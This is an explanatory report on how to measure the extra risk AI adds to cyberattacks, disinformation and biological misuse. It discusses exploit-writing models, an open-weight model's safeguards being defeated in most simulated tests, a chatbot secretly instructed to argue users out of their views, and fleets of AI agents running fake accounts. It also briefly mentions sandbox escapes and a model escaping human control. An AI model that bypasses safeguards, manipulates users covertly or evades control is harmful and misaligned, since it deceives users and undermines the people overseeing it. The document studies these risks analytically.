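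Each side can accept most of the other's measurements. Mythos may be only slightly better than its predecessors at finding flaws but far better at exploiting them. The two sides disagree about how much this greater skill at exploiting flaws raises the number of successful attacks. Tests that supply both the flaw and the target cannot measure that effect.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, warned in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Claude Mythos. He later became less certain, describing himself as "50/50" on that question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, a reply to critics.

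### Why the effect can reverse over time

The same search tool can supply attackers with flaws and help defenders remove them. Which effect is larger depends on timing. For flaws that have a published repair, a rough formula is

usable flaws = flaws published per month × (months until users install − months until attackers have an exploit)

The bracket is the time when an attacker has a working exploit and users are still exposed. If users install the patch before the attacker has a working exploit, the bracket counts as zero. The following figures are invented.

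| Period | Published per month | Months to install | Months to exploit | Usable at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| First three months with AI | 30 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Years later, slow installation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Years later, fast installation | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

In this example, defenders find and publish three times as many flaws in the first three months, but attackers need almost no time to exploit them, so the danger rises twelvefold. Years later, defenders have cleared most of the old flaws and publish half as many as before AI. Users are still worse off than before AI if they take two months to install patches, and become safer only if they install them in less than one month.

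The formula omits flaws that attackers discover and keep to themselves, which is where defenders stand to gain most. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Mozilla's argument that attackers have long been able to spend months looking for a single flaw, and that they lose this advantage when flaws become easy to find. The argument is strongest if both sides tend to find the same flaws, because each repair then removes one an attacker could have used. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence of such overlap.

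But overlap also makes delay more harmful. A flaw that Anthropic has found but not yet reported predates Mythos, so it adds no marginal risk by itself. It becomes more dangerous once attackers have a tool that would find it too. Anthropic accepts that the interim period brings new risks, but expects software to be much safer afterwards. That outcome also requires defenders to fix old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, and some devices will never receive an update.

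### After models of this class reached general use

Models of this class reached general use in June 2026, with safeguards against misuse. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that such abilities would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an "open-weight" model that anyone can download and run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the download by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI later tested the safeguards and met no resistance either.

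In that test, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) had GLM-5.3 attack six Firefox versions released in September and October, using only information public at the time. It succeeded against all six, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. Similar spending on Chrome produced no successful attack. The result strongly supports the prediction that exploit writing would become cheap. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

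Events in the autumn showed how little time defenders may have to fix flaws. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) describes September attacks on GitLab, a software development platform. That month, US government agencies had three days to fix a maximum-severity GitLab flaw (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). Even prompt updates may leave systems exposed. After an attempted attack in October, the Alpine Linux project discovered that upgrading GitLab had left a flaw open in another component (The Hacker News, 2026, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*).

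The most prominent case that month involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Silcock (2026) recounts in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that two security teams independently found both flaws with AI. A 2024 audit had already identified one of them, but the PHP Foundation had not fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and attackers were already using them when it was released. For the flaw identified in 2024, what had changed was that someone could now exploit it, and exploitation is the step where Epoch AI found the clearest jump. The attacks also depended on the leak, which no test of a model measures.

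Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if anyone could have downloaded Mythos in April. He cited the lack of visible disruption in the month after GLM-5.3's release. At the end of October, Lambert (2026) largely kept to this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that the Firefox exploit would still require victims to visit a malicious website.

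GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April. By the time it appeared, defenders had had months to search their software with Mythos, so a quiet September could mean that the danger was small or that the head start worked. The two models may also differ in ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos.

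The evidence counts against a forecast of immediate, widespread collapse after any such release, but it is not yet enough to distinguish a modest lasting increase in attacks from a temporary one. Garrity's figures stop in June, just as general use began, and a few prominent incidents in the autumn do not provide a rate to compare with a baseline.

The prediction that software will become safer will take longer to test, and the number of disclosed flaws is a misleading measure of it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model is even better at finding flaws, so the number disclosed could keep rising even while software improves. A better test would run the same model on successive versions of a program with a fixed budget and count the severe flaws it finds.

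## Disinformation: producing content, reaching people and changing minds

A tester can see within hours whether a software exploit works. The effects of disinformation, false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose, are much harder to observe. The people behind a campaign can publish everything they planned without changing a single mind. A full threat chain for such a campaign has six steps:

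1. Decision: a government, party, company or individual decides to run a campaign.
2. Production: they create the messages and the false identities behind them.
3. Distribution: they place the messages where the audience could see them, and platforms fail to remove them in time.
4. Exposure: people see the messages and pay attention.
5. Belief: some of those people change their minds.
6. Behaviour: some of them vote, donate or protest differently, or stay at home.

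AI clearly helps people produce disinformation. Analysts disagree about whether production was ever the bottleneck, and about whether changed votes are the right harm to measure.

### Two early chains

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) studies covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience, whether the messages are true or false. It lists four things that a propagandist using AI needs: a capable language model must exist, the propagandist must have access to it, there must be a way to distribute its output, and the output must affect the audience. The paper uses the list to sort possible countermeasures and gives no probabilities. Two of the four steps concern the supply of AI, and only one covers everything that happens in the audience.

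*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) sets out a longer chain, based on cases handled by investigators at Meta, Facebook's owner. It has ten steps: acquiring assets such as accounts, disguising them, gathering information, planning, testing a platform's defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, taking over other people's accounts, and surviving removal. The chain covers scams and espionage as well as propaganda. Hutchins also co-wrote the 2011 paper on the stages of a network intrusion.

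Nimmo and Hutchins limited Meta's chain to links that investigators can observe. They define "engagement" as any attempt to interact with outsiders, even if nobody responds. The Chinese network Spamouflage completed this link many times, although its posts typically drew no response from anyone outside the operation. Operators can therefore complete every link in the chain and still fail at exposure. They can also skip links, so an analyst cannot simply multiply ten probabilities.

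This difference in structure affects where AI seems to matter. AI can produce fake profile pictures and endlessly varied text, which help with several links in Meta's chain. An analyst who scores those links will find uplift in many places, but that uplift doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Forecasts before the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount that in January of that year the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. Commentators had already predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Most of these forecasts were based on the production step, where AI would make false content more plentiful, more convincing and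 easier to tailor to each reader.

Goldstein and colleagues had argued more carefully. They expected language models to attract new propagandists by lowering costs, and to help foreign ones avoid the language errors that often expose them. Investigators often caught campaigns because many accounts posted identical text, but a language model can write every post differently. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find the models useful, but not that the campaigns would work.

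In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and abundant, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of them. More supply would increase consumption only if this group could not already find enough, and nobody else has more attention to spare. AI could also make reliable news more appealing. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, they argued, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh this effect. They considered reaching people, rather than creating content, to be the bottleneck.

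Their argument depends on how a campaign divides its budget. Suppose content makes up a share c of the cost of reaching each person. If AI makes content free, the same budget reaches 1/(1 − c) times as many people. The audience grows by 11 per cent if c is 10 per cent, and tenfold if c is 90 per cent. Neither side measured this share, and it probably varies. A state broadcaster spends heavily on distribution, while a troll farm that employs people to write comments spends mostly on content.

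The sceptical argument has two gaps. Average consumption is a poor guide to harms that need only a few people, such as violence. In 2016 a Russian troll farm used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have happened without it. The evidence also comes mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge.

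### What the counts from 2024 can show

After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine *WIRED* had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Among false claims about the US election, one organisation recorded seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, as AI-generated items. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of political deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) are deceptive.

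A large saving in production can make little difference, as the best-known American case shows. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the recording took 20 minutes and cost $1. If an impersonator would have charged $200, AI made this step 200 times cheaper. The caller still had to phone the same number of voters and convince them that the president was speaking.

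Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, followed the elections most closely. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) reports their early count, which found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. That figure was a minimum, because some of the 112 had not yet taken place. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the researchers confirmed 16 viral cases in the British campaign and found no meaningful effect on the British, French or European Parliament results. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024) reports that they found far more viral cases in the US campaign, though still a moderate number. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now*, also concluded that AI disinformation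 was rarer and less effective than most people had expected.

Stockwell told the British parliament in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that AI produced only a small part of the misleading content, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

These reviews count strongly against the forecasts of catastrophe, but they cannot exclude small effects. If false content reached one voter in ten and changed the vote of one in a hundred of those, the result would move by 0.1 percentage points. Opinion polls often miss by several points and nobody can rerun the election without AI, so researchers would correctly report "no evidence of an effect" whether the true effect was zero or 0.1 points.

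The counts also cover mostly pictures, sound and video that somebody recognised as artificial, whereas Goldstein and colleagues chose to study text, partly because it is harder to recognise as artificial. If a troll farm replaced its writers with a language model, a deepfake database would not record the change. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their source may have missed cases, but note that another list covering a slightly longer period had only 133 entries.

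### Debate champions against AI

Few of the 2024 cases involved AI that could argue back. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that ability in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

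The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
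| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed minds more. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a propagandist would lose little persuasive power by making things up.

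The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence. This is some evidence for the last step of the chain, although giving away a few pence is much easier than changing a vote.

The effects faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

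Marginal risk depends on how AI compares with the people a campaign could otherwise employ. Per conversation, AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters. It could increase the number of conversations by a much larger factor, since a canvasser in the study cost £140 an hour and could talk to only one person at a time. But that increase depends on enough people wanting to talk, and the experiments paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues name limited attention and access to platforms as barriers to mass persuasion.

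### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group of 1,422, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. It could do so at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

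| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the last row | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade its users, because only a third of them had seen basic income mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the covert chatbot's users still never saw basic income mentioned.

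Rarity explains only part of the gap between the two effects. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives about 0.068 standard deviations for each person who heard it. The tenfold gap therefore splits into two factors:

0.36 / 0.034 ≈ (1 / 0.51) × (0.36 / 0.068) ≈ 2 × 5

On a logarithmic scale, lower exposure accounts for just under 30 per cent of the gap, and weaker persuasion per person exposed accounts for the rest. The persuasion factor is uncertain because the interval around 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136. Even at the upper end, the open conversation was more than twice as effective.

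Several factors may explain the weaker persuasion. A covert conversation included a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Some people had heard the argument weeks before the final survey, and those with an opportunity to hear it in the last 24 hours showed a larger effect. Repetition did not clearly help. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

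Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary one, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would therefore risk losing customers.

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than in real life. Few Americans have fixed views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues paid participants to keep chatting. Other features made it harder. The instructions were deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the model specifically to persuade, as a determined company could.

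### Checking the units

The two open-persuasion results, about 13 points in the British experiments and 21 in the American one, measure different things. The first is an average movement along a 100-point scale, while the second is a change in the share of people who support a policy. An average movement of 13 points does not mean that 13 per cent of people changed sides, because many may have moved a little without crossing the midpoint.

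The American study used a five-point scale, which has four intervals, so its effect of 0.49 points is about 12 per cent of the scale's length, close to the British result. Measured in the same unit, the two studies therefore found similar effects for one open conversation. If an analyst multiplied voters by 13 per cent in one model and by 21 per cent in the other, the models' values would differ only because of the units.

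Shares of conversations can mislead in the same way. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that only 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. The share of users who discussed these topics may be much higher. If such conversations were spread evenly, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one about the election. In practice they cluster among people interested in politics. In the covert experiment, the chatbot raised basic income in 3.4 per cent of conversations but reached 60 per cent of users. With an even spread it would have reached about 90 per cent.

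### From one conversation to an election

With the units settled, a simple product gives the number of people whose position a campaign changes:

converts = people reached × share who engage × effect × share of the effect that lasts until the vote

Consider a hypothetical referendum with ten million voters, half of whom disagree with the campaign. In both American treatments, the chatbot argued against people's existing views, so only those five million count as possible converts. Suppose the campaign can reach half of them.

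The effect of open persuasion is 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues did not measure how long it lasted, but in a pilot in which a chatbot made the case for social media, about 60 per cent of the pilot's effect remained after three weeks. The example therefore assumes a conversation three weeks before the vote. The effect of covert persuasion is 1 point. This is an average over everyone who used the chatbot, including people who never heard the argument, so multiplying it by the share exposed would count non-exposure twice. The example also assumes that covert persuasion continues until the vote, so its effect has no time to fade.

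| Campaign | People reached | Share who engage | Effect | Share lasting | Converts | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion, few take part | 2.5 million | 1% | 21 points | 60% | 3,150 | 0.03 points |
| Open persuasion, many take part | 2.5 million | 20% | 21 points | 60% | 63,000 | 0.63 points |
| Covert persuasion in a popular chatbot | 2.5 million | already included | 1 point | 100% | 25,000 | 0.25 points |

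The first two rows use the same effect and differ only in how many people agree to talk, so two analysts could accept every number in both studies and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of twenty. An analyst who starts from the victory over the debate champions and assumes that such conversations will become common arrives at the second row and sees a serious threat. An analyst who has read how seldom people discuss politics with a chatbot arrives at the first row and sees almost no threat.

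The third row makes the covert experiment less reassuring. Its effect per person is 21 times smaller than that of an open conversation, but it yields eight times as many converts as the first row because it doesn't require anyone's consent. It is also the least certain estimate, with an interval for the 1-point effect that runs from 92,500 people gained to 40,000 lost.

Whether any of this changes a result depends on how close the vote is. Each convert moves a vote from one side to the other, so the margin moves by twice the change in support. If the campaign's side could be anywhere from ten points behind to ten ahead, with every margin equally likely, the chance of turning defeat into victory is 0.3 per cent in the first row, 6.3 per cent in the second and 2.5 per cent in the third. Opponents with similar tools could cancel much of the effect, more easily against an open campaign than against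 one they had not discovered.

### Groups of AI agents

A newer argument concerns groups of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each agent could run its own account, with a consistent personality and history, while the group pursues a common aim. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* argues that these identities can last across platforms and election cycles, so influence need not depend on isolated moments of persuasion. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has made networks of fake accounts harder to detect by removing many of the repetitive behaviours that exposed older ones.

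If this is right, AI would help with distribution and exposure as well as production. It could also change beliefs without winning an argument. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that many separate comments can make a view seem widely held, and people may then adjust their own. Neither persuasion study tested this, because every conversation had only one persuader. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that form relationships with people and later feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative", so their paper is not evidence against that possibility today.

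The sceptics' general objection still applies. A thousand agents need a thousand accounts, along with the email addresses, phone numbers and internet connections behind them, and a platform can look for patterns in those even when the text varies. The agents also compete for the same limited attention. Simon and Altay argued in *Generative AI and elections* (2024) that people should worry more about humans than about AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results are among the most alarming, note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

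The covert experiment offers some evidence on lasting relationships, since its participants used the same chatbot for three months. Those who trusted it more seemed to change their views more (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. People may also respond differently to an apparent friend than to an assistant.

Known cases provide only partial evidence. The Regulatory Review reports that in June 2026 OpenAI announced it had disrupted a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts for Americans about tariffs, AI policy and data centres. This shows that a company can catch some people who misuse its own model, but not how many operators run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

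### Harms that do not end in votes

If an analyst's last step is changed votes, the estimate counts every other harm as zero. Goldstein and colleagues identify two such harms that don't require anyone to adopt a false belief. Propagandists may only want to distract people from an awkward story, or they may weaken trust in information generally, so that people doubt true reports as well as false ones.

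Stockwell found signs of such harms in the 2024 campaigns, although he saw no conclusive evidence that AI had changed a result. Some voters were unsure whether what they saw was authentic. A British candidate suffered online abuse after people wrongly claimed that he was an AI invention. Pornographic deepfakes distressed the female politicians they depicted and might discourage women from standing. This last harm requires only that someone produces the images and others see them, even if no viewer believes they are real. Making content easier to produce therefore matters much more for this harm than for efforts to win votes.

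The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) followed the 2025 elections and found people using AI for financial scams as well as for attempts to reduce turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded four scams from their count of political cases because they considered them a separate problem. The two studies differ in scope, so videos that count as harm in one are left out of the other.

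Dishonest politicians can also gain an advantage, called the "liar's dividend", by dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a real danger, but their essay deals only with political misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier doubt that AI adds much to it, since politicians dismissed authentic recordings before these tools existed. They think success depends more on partisanship and on how much people already trust the politician. They may be right about the baseline, but a denial should be more believable once everyone knows that convincing fakes are easy to make. A count of deceptive deepfakes cannot measure this effect, because the recordings being dismissed are real.

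A defence can reduce one kind of harm and increase the other. If a platform exposes a campaign quickly, fewer people change their votes. But news of the exposure can make people suspicious of authentic sources, and some propagandists want publicity for that reason. In 2018, Instagram removed about a hundred accounts run by a Russian troll farm, which then falsely claimed that it had already decided the US midterm elections. Nimmo and Hutchins call this tactic "perception hacking". People ridiculed that claim, but a more anxious public might believe a later one. Simon, Altay and Mercier warn that exaggerated forecasts about AI can also reduce trust in accurate news.

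## The marginal-risk framework: one template for three domains

The disputes about biological attacks, software flaws and disinformation are all about what AI adds to a danger that already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, was an early attempt to explain such disputes with a single template. The paper is about open-weight models, whose developers can neither monitor their use nor take them back after release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that research on the dangers had become contentious because studies covered different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

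### Six parts of a complete assessment

The template adapts threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out in advance who might attack a system and how. A complete assessment has six parts:

1. Threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources and in what way.
2. Existing risk: how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: what already protects people, such as spam filters, laws and payments to those who report software flaws.
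4. Evidence of marginal risk: what open-weight models add to the existing risk, given the existing defences.
5. Ease of new defences: how well people could respond to the added risk, including with AI.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what the conclusion takes for granted.

The six parts are steps in an assessment, not in an attack, and nobody multiplies them together. A threat chain belongs in the first part, so two analysts can complete all six parts for the same threat using different chains.

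Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions in two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers already had search tools, defenders could use the same models, and no attacker was known to have used an open-weight model for this purpose. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people because users can adapt an open-weight model to depict a particular person, some of these models run on a phone, and the images had already harmed people.

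The paper's verdict on software flaws depended on how it defined the threat. It assessed only the search for flaws and noted that creating malware would need a separate analysis. In the dispute over Claude Mythos, the model's clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws, which an assessment of the search step alone would have missed. The verdict also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic gave defenders that advantage in April 2026 by restricting access to Mythos, but another developer could have released such a model to everyone.

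### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it addressed each part of the template fully, partly or not at all. Among those studies, Gopal and colleagues (2023) considered whether untrained people could use open-weight models to obtain a pandemic pathogen, Seger and colleagues (2023) discussed malware among other risks of open release, and Musser (2023) calculated how much money language models could save a propagandist.

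| Part of the template | Biological: Gopal and colleagues | Cyber: Seger and colleagues | Disinformation: Musser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Partial | Full |
| Existing risk | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Existing defences | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ease of new defences | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | Absent | Full |

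The seven studies most often omitted evidence of marginal risk and a statement of assumptions, each missing from four studies. Only one study, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, fully addressed every part of the framework.

The biological study did not compare the models' information with what anyone could find on the internet. The cyber study did not make that comparison either, and did not consider closed models whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed. Musser showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but did not examine whether it works or what it costs to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues thought distribution probably costs more than writing. If so, even if writing were free, a campaign could reach less than twice as many people on the same budget.

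They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open-weight models increase the risk. A missing comparison doesn't show that the risk is low, either.

The debate over biological risk illustrates how the marginal-risk framework explains the disagreements. One researcher finds that a language model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and warns that the model is dangerous. Another points out that the same information is already online and sees little to worry about. They can agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions, because only the second has considered the risk that existed without the model.

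The scores do not test this explanation, because the sample has only one study for each kind of misuse. A proper test would score alarmed and sceptical studies of the same threat and check whether they differ in the parts they cover.

Other cases give the explanation mixed support. It fits the argument over Mythos, where the two sides emphasised different steps. But RAND and OpenAI both used an internet-only comparison and still drew different lessons from similar results. The people who best predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices also disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

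### Internet-only groups and the tools of 2021

The template requires comparing risk against a baseline but does not specify which one. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk relative to closed models or older technologies such as web search, and they also allow hypothetical baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper's review of company policies found that developers did not consistently specify which type they used.

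The control groups in the biological trials had the internet but no language models. OpenAI uses a baseline from a specific year in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that determines when its models need stronger safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that quotes the policy, a model reaches the threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would.

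The internet-only and 2021 baselines both exclude today's chatbots, but the difference between them grows over time. An internet-only group uses the internet as it is on the day of the trial, including instructional videos and articles posted since 2021. If that material improves, the control group does better and the measured uplift shrinks, even though the model is the same. The 2021 baseline stays fixed, but testers can't run a control group in 2021 conditions, so they have to estimate how much worse today's internet-only group would have done with the older tools.

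OpenAI's other thresholds use different reference points. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research refers to what the company's researchers could do in 2024. The "High" cyber threshold refers to "existing bottlenecks" but gives no year. Outside the companies, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* sets its baseline at no significant use of AI.

### One test result, three baselines

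Suppose, using invented figures, that a trial finds that 24 per cent of novices can complete a necessary step of an attack with the help of a new model. Attackers make ten attempts a year, and anyone who completes this step has a 5 per cent chance of completing the rest of the attack. With the model's help, the expected number of successful attacks is therefore 10 × 0.24 × 0.05, or 0.12 a year.

| Baseline | Success at the step | Attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks a year added by the new model | Increase |
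|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 6-fold |
| Today's internet without AI | 6% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 4-fold |
| Today's internet with existing AI models | 22% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.09-fold |

If a company requires strong safeguards for any model that adds at least 0.05 attacks a year, the new model needs them under either baseline without AI, but not under the baseline that includes existing AI models. The analysts may agree about the test result, the attackers and every other step. They have a scope difference because they compare the model with different periods, and further trials of the model cannot settle it.

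The three results are consistent because the sixfold increase since 2021 is the product of 1.5 from better online material, 3.67 from earlier AI models and 1.09 from the new model. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs the whole increase, while a company deciding whether to withhold one model needs the last factor, if the other models will remain available whatever it does.

The last factor also depends on whether attackers can use the existing models. If safeguards stop every attacker, the baseline success rate is still 6 per cent, and an open-weight release of the new model adds 0.09 attacks a year. If half of the attackers can bypass the safeguards, the baseline success rate is 14 per cent and the release adds 0.05 attacks a year, which is exactly the company's limit. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, since users can sometimes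 get around their restrictions. A post-AI baseline therefore requires another uncertain estimate, the share of attackers whom existing safeguards stop.

### How small increments add up

A model can look harmless compared with its predecessors even as total risk grows. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a "slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially.

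Whether the success rate at a step grows exponentially depends on the rule. Suppose companies may release any model that raises the rate by up to 10 per cent of the best existing model's rate. Starting from 4 per cent, ten releases that each make the largest permitted increase bring the rate to 10 per cent, and twenty bring it to 27 per cent. If the limit were 0.4 percentage points per release, twenty releases would bring the rate to 12 per cent. A rule that capped the rate at 8 per cent, double the starting rate, would block the eighth 10 per cent increase.

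The same problem arises when several companies release models at once. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and access to any one of them raises novices' success rate from 6 to 24 per cent. Withdrawing one model changes nothing while the other two remain, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the three models together add 18 percentage points. The Shapley decomposition assigns 6 points to each company.

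This gap between marginal risk and a share of the total came up in a discussion of the blog post *Marginal risk is BS*. One participant argued that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be a third to a tenth of the total. Another disagreed. The objection is right about marginal risk in the strict sense, though the original calculation is a reasonable way to divide responsibility.

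The post compares AI companies to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing a pandemic. A second laboratory with equally poor security would not excuse the first. Marginal risk, calculated correctly, also counts against both laboratories, so the example does not show that it is a bad measure. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the combined monthly risk is 1.99 per cent, and each laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the risk from the other.

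*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), explains why marginal risk depends on the type of harm. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users, whatever other companies do. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk. A competitor's unsafe model might make a company's safeguards against deliberate misuse almost pointless, but only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both together. According to the brief, the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

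In practice, a company that wants to relax its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker must first establish what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Competitors may keep this information secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to judge its competitors harshly, which could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

Relative standards can work well in other fields. The brief cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as the best systems become safer. With a post-AI baseline, the standard falls instead, because the baseline includes the most dangerous models already available and each unsafe release makes the next one look more acceptable.

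### Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum

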